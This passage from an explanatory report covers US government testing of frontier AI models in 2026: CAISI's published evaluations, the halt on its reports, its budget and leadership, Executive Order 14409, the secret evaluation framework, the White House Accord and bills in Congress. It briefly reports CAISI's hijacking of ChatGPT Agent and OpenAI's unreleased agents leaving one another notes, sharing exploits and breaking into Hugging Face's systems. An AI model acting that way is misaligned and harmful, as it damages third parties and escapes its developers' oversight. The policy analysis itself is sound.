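The October practices would not cover the attack on ChatGPT Agent. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and they treat a hijacked agent as following its attacker's instructions. Such an attack could still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older guidelines. A company that wants to prepare for both kinds of incident needs both sets of advice.

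## More than 40 evaluations: what was published and who decides

When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it wrote that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This was the only number in the announcement. Since NIST gave it on the day it announced the agreements, it almost certainly doesn't include any evaluations done under them.

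### What NIST may have counted

The word "such" is ambiguous. The previous sentence is about CAISI's agreements with developers, which NIST said enable tests before release, "post-deployment assessment and other research". Read strictly, NIST's count includes only work under those agreements, which would exclude every evaluation of a Chinese model, but it could also include everything CAISI had tested.

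NIST also didn't say what counts as one evaluation. The 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones could count as one evaluation, as three (one for each DeepSeek model) or as seven (if the American models are counted too). If one team tests a model's hacking abilities and another tests its abilities in biology, that could be one evaluation or two.

If the count began with the first memoranda in August 2024, 40 evaluations would be about two a month. A small office could manage that if many tests were as short as the one-week test of Claude Opus 4.6, but probably not if each was as thorough as the published test of o1.

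NIST did not name any of the unreleased models. Mythos Preview may have been one, since only selected organisations had access to it in May, but NIST did not disclose whether CAISI had tested it by then. Others may have been early versions that a developer later changed or dropped.

### Five reports by May, eight by December

Some accounts treated "completed" as if it meant "published". The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credited the centre with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". NIST keeps a public list of CAISI's output, and it contains far fewer. CAISI and its predecessor had published five evaluation reports by the day of the announcement, and CAISI has published three more since:

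| Published | Models under test | Country | Time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | Before release |
| December 2024 | o1 | US | Before release |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | After release |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | After release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | After release |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | After release |
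| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | After launch, before the weights were public |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | After release |

The table leaves out guidance and studies of method, such as CAISI's search for cheating in its own test records.

CAISI had published at most one in eight of its evaluations by May on the loose reading of NIST's figure, and only two of more than 40 on the strict reading. It published both of those under President Biden, before it was renamed CAISI in June 2025. The centre has not published a report on an American model since the renaming, though its later reports include American models for comparison.

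Part of the gap exists because a report on an unreleased model would reveal a company's plans, and because some tests are probably too narrow to interest anyone outside the project. But the first reason no longer applies once the model is on sale. In 2024 the institute published its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the launch, and those on o1 after 13 days.

### The June instruction

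On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented an AI executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

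The instruction reportedly came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not explain it publicly. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". It is unclear how long the halt was meant to last, because Gizmodo wrote of a pause, while Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that officials had told the centre to stop.

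Outsiders cannot easily tell what the instruction stopped. CAISI had published no report on an American model for almost 18 months, so no visible series of those reports ended in June. Reports on Chinese models soon resumed, first on GLM-5.2 and then on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI dated the GLM-5.2 report 8 July but quoted the developer's market value as of 17 July, so it must have published the final text after the cover date. Officials may have lifted the pause, approved these reports individually or never meant the pause to cover Chinese models.

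The contents of the reports did change. In the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST reported that the Chinese models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on these narratives. The June instruction may not be the reason, because CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was published in May, and its nine benchmarks did not cover them either.

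### Questions from Congress

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research.

Budd's two main reasons for publication were that open findings help other researchers and the organisations that build tests, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models show how those models compare with American ones. He added that its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws let businesses avoid unsafe products. The second reason is persuasive for Chinese models, but it doesn't show why CAISI should publish its results on American ones. For those, Budd relied on the broader claim that openness helps research.

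He wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to work together, and did not ask the White House to choose between them. He praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged that foreign states might steal American technology or poison training data. But he also pointed out that the June executive order lets the director of the NSA, an agency used to secrecy, decide when to share the results of its classified tests with developers and researchers.

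On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He asked why the government had blocked CAISI's assessment reports, why it had removed the documentation of the testing agreements and why the centre had lost two directors. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, a task assigned to it in the AI Action Plan. He requested answers by 1 September.

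On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) reported in a story on ABC News that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that the White House had not answered specific questions about it. The claim about publishing is too broad, since CAISI had published three reports on Chinese models and its advice on AI agents since June. It is true of evaluations of American models, which the May agreements concern.

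In November, Cairncross's office also declined to hand over key papers on the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Secrecy or publication

Publishing an evaluation can cause harm by showing attackers which model to use and how to draw out a dangerous ability. Companies also give CAISI unreleased models voluntarily, so a developer that expects an unflattering report just before a launch might offer less access, or none.

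These are good reasons to withhold some details and delay some reports, but not to withhold every result. In April, two months before the instruction, UK AISI had published a detailed evaluation of Mythos Preview, including how often it completed a simulated attack on a company network. Withholding American results could not make that information secret again. Some weeks after officials reportedly stopped publication, partly because of Mythos Preview, CAISI itself published hacking scores for that model in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If those scores were safe to publish there, it is hard to see why similar scores would be dangerous in a report on an American model.

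AP compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the results with the public and set standards. The comparison has limits because published AI test results, unlike crash-test results, could help people cause harm. But AI buyers, like car buyers, have little way to check a manufacturer's claims themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from testers they choose. This is an overstatement, given the British institute's reports, but the point is fair for most American models.

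Publication also matters more for CAISI than for an agency that could order a company to fix its model. The prospect of a public report would give a company some reason to fix a serious flaw. Without that prospect, CAISI has to rely on the company's goodwill or on other parts of the government.

Even a short summary after each launch would let outsiders check how many of the "more than 40" evaluations involved serious testing, and whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are now supplying models. The summary could keep the tasks and methods secret.

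### A small budget

AP put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two accounts imply similar British budgets, between $80 million and $90 million.

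CAISI's budget limits how many models it can test and how deeply, because long hacking tests and trials with people are expensive. Three more developers mean more launches to cover, often at short notice. The announcement did not mention more money or staff for the extra work.

Transformer noted that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. The difference in resources could explain this. CAISI may also have focused on the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, or its findings may be secret. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 suggests that it doesn't lack skill, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

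Congress has considered giving the centre more money. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed in June. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the British institute has, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

### Two directors in four months

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, became director and lost the post after four days. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was in its dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

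Political pressure is a more likely explanation for Burns's departure than his previous job or his performance. It was reasonable to object that he would oversee tests of his former employer and its competitors, but the department must have known where he had worked when it hired him. Four days is also too short a time to judge anyone's performance.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). In his letter, Khanna cites reports that the White House had ousted both men, but also writes that Fall resigned. The public evidence of interference is therefore much weaker in Fall's case.

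NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI and still held both posts in November. Testing can continue under an acting director, but an acting director has a harder time settling disputes with a company or defending the centre inside the government. Fall, who had spoken for CAISI when NIST announced the May agreements, left less than three months later.

### Commerce and the National Cyber Director

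While CAISI was losing directors, other officials were disputing whether it should lead the testing. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy from inside the White House. Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the office has about 85 staff and few powers of its own, so its influence depends heavily on the president's confidence in its director. Cairncross told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity.

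In spring 2026 his office proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, national security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should handle models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own. Commerce officials replied that companies would end their voluntary cooperation if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon.

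Both sides had a point. The intelligence agencies know how real attackers work and can use secret material, which CAISI cannot do alone. Commerce was right that foreign customers might distrust a model that American spies had examined before release. Its prediction that companies would withdraw is less convincing, because Anthropic has let the government's nuclear weapons agency test its models since 2024, and NSA specialists took part in the institute's test of o1. Those companies accepted security agencies as participants, but they might still object to an intelligence agency being in charge.

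Opponents of a formal programme also used CAISI's agreements as an argument against it. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order. The Next Web reports that this draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. Frazier says David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had urged him to cancel the signing, pointing out that leading companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

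The order Trump signed in June put the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* also reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

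That month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market, apparently only days after CAISI had tested the model. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to Trump. Johnson wrote more favourably in July that the White House had made the centre's work a key means of judging which models represent a leap in ability. Officials may have valued the results without giving CAISI much say in how to respond to them.

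### An informal line to the White House

AP reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. AP did not name the office or establish whether it could change CAISI's findings or would only receive them.

Critics told AP that the White House might politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to biological weapons, or that CAISI might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Events in the spring and summer make the worry reasonable. According to the press, the White House had already removed a director and helped stop CAISI's reports, although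 CAISI had no formal reporting line to it.

AP calls CAISI an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it never had much formal protection. It belongs to NIST, whose parent department answers to the president, and no law sets out its duties. The White House already had influence over CAISI, and the new arrangement may partly reflect that. But if a finding is withheld, Congress and the public will find it harder to learn who made the decision under an informal arrangement than under a formal one, because there may be no written order.

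Others told AP that closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence would address a weakness, since CAISI had only a marginal role when the government decided what to do about Mythos. This view has some support from Britain, where UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer counts such links among the reasons for the institute's influence. The institute has still kept publishing critical findings about companies' products, and there is no sign that the prime minister's office has told it to stop. It also has a much larger budget than CAISI.

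There is less reason to hope for more money, because Congress sets CAISI's regular budget. The White House can request more and persuade allies to support the request, but in June the House's own spending ceiling kept lawmakers from proposing more than $20 million.

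## What binds the companies and the government

No law sets out CAISI's duties, and no known federal law requires AI developers to do anything for CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to the testing voluntarily. If one of them declined to send its next model, CAISI could test the model after launch, as any customer can, but it has no known way to make the company provide it earlier.

Nothing published lets CAISI delay or block a release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that the administration had not disclosed any controls it expected to impose because of test results. The unpublished agreements could contain something firmer, such as a promise by the companies to wait for CAISI's findings before releasing a model. If the agreements are memoranda of understanding, though, the government probably could not enforce such a promise in court.

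State law does not fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hand over models for testing.

Other parts of the government have more power than CAISI. The export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market in June did not depend on any agreement between Anthropic and CAISI, so a company that volunteers for testing can still face compulsory measures afterwards.

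The public knows even less about what the government owes the companies. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization, which gives developers some protection whatever the agreements contain. No known rule requires CAISI to finish a test before a model's launch date or to tell the company everything it finds.

### Why a company might cooperate anyway

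Access to expertise is the best documented motive. Microsoft gave it as a reason for its agreement, and the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent show that the help can be useful. The other motives are inferences, because none of the three companies has publicly cited them.

Government contracts plausibly bind the companies, because a company that wants the government's business has a reason not to refuse its testers. All three companies sell AI to federal agencies, and CAISI helps the government's purchasing agency evaluate products. The programme for Trump's September launch of an AI website for public services also listed Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as sponsors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But no published document makes a contract depend on cooperation with CAISI.

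Reputation may matter too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. A company that openly refused government testing would look bad to many of these people. But it could quietly stop supplying models with little damage to its reputation, because CAISI does not publish which companies are supplying them.

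Lawsuits give companies another reason to seek outside tests. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI now faces a class action over the breach. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A record of government testing could help a company argue that it had taken reasonable care, but it could also hurt a company that knew of a flaw and didn't fix it.

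Companies may also cooperate because they expect stricter rules if they don't. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the voluntary arrangements in the executive order Trump signed in June "could harden into de facto compliance expectations", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said they could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Voluntary testing can help companies avoid such rules. In May, Trump's former adviser David Sacks cited the companies' agreements with CAISI as a reason not to sign a stronger order.

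### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements. It created a second route by which the government can see unreleased models. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI or the agreements. The part on frontier models works as follows:

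1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cyber defence agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
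3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's third step allows the government up to 30 days of access, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's full 30 days would begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. Many accounts shortened this step, such as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, which describes access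 "for 30 days before deployment".

Officials presumably need to test a model to decide whether it is covered, but the order does not specify whether that test counts toward the 30 days. It also sets no date for a company that skips the trusted partners and releases its model directly to the public.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are in charge of setting this up. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. Because the director is also CAISI's acting head, CAISI has indirect input. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* overstates NIST's role by listing it among the agencies building the classified tests.

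Tom's Hardware also reported that the draft Trump refused to sign in May gave the government 90 days. Morrison Foerster attributed his refusal to concern that the draft could make American AI less competitive.

The order overlaps with the May agreements most directly in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind could in principle send the same model to CAISI for hacking tests under its agreement and to the NSA under the order. If the two agencies disagreed about how dangerous it was, the NSA would decide whether it became a covered frontier model. NIST described the CAISI agreements as covering national security risks in general and assessment after release, while the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities and its access period ends before any release.

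The order also places only narrow limits on government power. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but this does not ban licensing under other laws. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used its power over exports against Anthropic later the same month.

The order gives companies no remedy either, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Its access terms are to include "appropriate" protection for confidential information and intellectual property. A developer that thought officials had broken those terms would have to rely on other law or a separate contract.

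### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

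On 4 August officials went over the evaluation framework with invited companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also lists Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the text. Neither source names xAI, but their lists may be incomplete, so xAI could be taking part.

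The White House decided to give the details only to companies in the process, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported from three sources. What outsiders know of the contents comes from leaks. The fullest summary is by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*:

- A covered model is reportedly closed (its weights are not public), "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms.
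- Officials want models that are as close to launch as possible, not early versions.
- Officials from several parts of the administration, not a single agency, carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may have only limited access to it.

If these reports are right, the framework is stricter in some respects than anything NIST disclosed about the May agreements. NIST mentioned no limit on how a company could use its own model while CAISI tested it. Such a limit would address a gap, because companies often use new models internally for months before release. It would also make participation more burdensome, since staff might have to stop using their best model for up to 30 days.

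The preference for testing nearly finished models avoids the trouble testers had with an early version of o1 in 2024, but it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems.

Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or change its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one of the same ability. The exclusion might spare smaller developers some work, but Nolan reports that some of them fear losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval. CAISI's agreements may still cover open-weight models from Google, Microsoft or xAI, since NIST referred to "AI models" without qualification.

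The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the framework's tests as measuring offensive cyber capabilities. If so, CAISI and the companies' other partners would still be responsible for testing whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons.

### The request to let American testers go first

In September, US officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers examine new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. In 2024, the two countries' institutes worked in parallel.

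The order of testing matters when the launch date is fixed. If American testers take most of a month and UK AISI begins only after they finish, it could have a few days left, or none. Developers might then lose some useful criticism, because UK AISI has far more staff than CAISI and a longer public record of finding flaws in safeguards.

Executive Order 14409 gives the government access before "other trusted partners", which could include a foreign government's institute. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify.

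The known request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. A similar request would most obviously be difficult for Microsoft, which announced agreements with CAISI and UK AISI on the same day. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft promised either of them first access to its models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed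 the text, but Microsoft did not sign.

Under the one-page accord, each company is to set up internal controls over its models, check them internally, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in ways their developers did not intend.

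CAISI's agreements mainly provide for tests of what a model can do before its public release. But the Hugging Face breach began inside OpenAI, with a model the company had not released. Nolan writes that OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when agents that were struggling with security tasks began to leave one another notes and later shared partial exploits. A CAISI test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this. Controls in place from the start of the model's development might have caught it.

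The accord has no penalties, and it had no timetable when the companies signed it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it makes industry self-regulation Washington's response to the recent safety failures. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks, who did not sign, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

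### The external auditors

The timetable came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, names no Commerce Department official among those who attended, so CAISI may have had no part in the meeting. The companies made these commitments:

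| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

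The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but they are awkwardly ordered. A company may hire its auditor a month before writing the standards the auditor will check. The board committee may then meet on the day the standards take effect, with little evidence of how well they work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board review by then, which is weaker than a promise to hold it. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

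The companies will also write the standards and choose, and presumably pay, their own auditors, which can be a problem. American companies that sell shares to the public also pay their auditors, but safeguards reduce the problem there. Federal law requires the audits, the standards are public, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work. The accord has no known equivalent of that board.

CAISI could fill part of this gap by publishing standards for such audits or sharing its test results with the auditors, but no official has announced either step. For now, an auditor would examine whether a company's controls work and CAISI would examine what the company's models can do, and neither would necessarily see the other's findings.

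The three companies from the May announcement have joined different combinations of these measures:

| Measure | Google | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Voluntary framework, August | Named as a participant | Named as a participant | Not named |
| Request on British testing, September | No known request | No known request | No known request |
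| White House Accord, September | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Auditors and other deadlines, December | Agreed | Not a party | Agreed, through SpaceX |

Google has therefore accepted every measure known to apply to it. Microsoft accepts government testing but has not promised under the accord to hire an auditor. NIST's announcement is still the only public evidence of government testing for xAI.

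### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would replace some of this goodwill with law. None has passed. As Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

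- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

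The requirement for approval makes the biggest practical difference. If the regulator only has the power to block, a model goes on sale unless the regulator acts in time. Under Schiff's proposal, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. A regulator as small as CAISI would tend to miss dangerous models under the first system and delay harmless ones under the second.

All three proposals would return the leading role to Commerce, whereas Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the decisive vote on hacking ability. Trahan argued in August that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI would be an obvious source of staff and methods for a new Commerce regulator, though it would have to become a different kind of body. Companies now send CAISI their models partly because they see it as a helpful partner, and they might be more guarded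 with an office that could stop a launch.

The proposals are unlikely to become law soon. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto any bill that did pass.

### Should testing be mandatory?

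Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it adapts quickly as the work changes. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without waiting for Congress, and it can agree on new kinds of tests as models gain new abilities. Willing companies also give testers help that would be hard to specify in a law, as OpenAI did when UK AISI tested its safeguards in 2025. A company forced to take part might submit a heavily protected model on the last permitted day and answer no questions.

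Critics reply that a voluntary system works best with companies that are already careful, because a developer that is careless about safety or short of time can decline to submit its models. Congress could also pass a law that requires access but lets the testers decide how to use it.

There is also some evidence that companies are less likely to stop cooperating than supporters fear. In the spring, Commerce officials predicted that companies would withdraw if intelligence agencies ran the tests. The order then put the NSA in a leading role, and Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to this. However, agreeing in a meeting commits them to little, and outsiders do not know whether any of them has since submitted a model.

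The argument for giving testers power to act is that a company might otherwise ignore a bad result. A company is likely to find the most worrying abilities in its most capable model, which is also the one it most wants to sell. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. A company could disregard a government report in the same way. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

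The government may already have enough power, since it can restrict exports, prosecute crimes and choose whose products to buy. In the documented cases, companies also fixed serious flaws without being ordered to. But export controls are a blunt way to respond to a test, and when the government used these controls in June, CAISI's findings had little apparent influence.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook does not work if only the companies can read it. The two disagree about how much regulation is desirable, but both object to officials having power without public rules. If a threshold is not published, companies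 that have not seen it cannot plan around it and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly.

Opponents of mandatory testing worry most about speed. CAISI judged in July that the best Chinese open-weight model was about four months behind the American frontier in hacking. A compulsory 30-day wait would use up a quarter of that lead. The delay would not grow with each release if developers worked on the next model during the wait, because each model would still arrive only 30 days late. The reported limits on employees' access could make the delays add up, because a developer that cannot use its newest model in its own research may take longer to finish the next one. A law could avoid much of the delay by letting tests run while the company prepares for launch.

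The other worry is that rules favour large firms. If preparing a model for government tests cost every developer $2 million, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $20 million. Lawmakers could address this by exempting all but the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.

The present system also disadvantages small firms. Large companies saw the August framework while smaller ones had to guess what it contained, and Zuckerberg drafted the accord and circulated it before the lunch. If there were a public rule with a clear threshold, a small developer would at least know whether the rule applied to it.

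Congress could require companies to give CAISI access to their models without also requiring approval before release, though much of the dispute treats the two as one proposal. Requiring access to the few most capable models for testing would close the largest gap in the May agreements, which is that a company can stop taking part. This requirement would not by itself delay any launch. Requiring approval before release would do more to stop a dangerous model, but it would need a regulator with far more staff than CAISI has and tests reliable enough to justify a refusal. The low scores that testers got from o1's faulty early version, and the wide uncertainty in the laboratory trial with beginners, suggest that such reliable tests will be hard to achieve.
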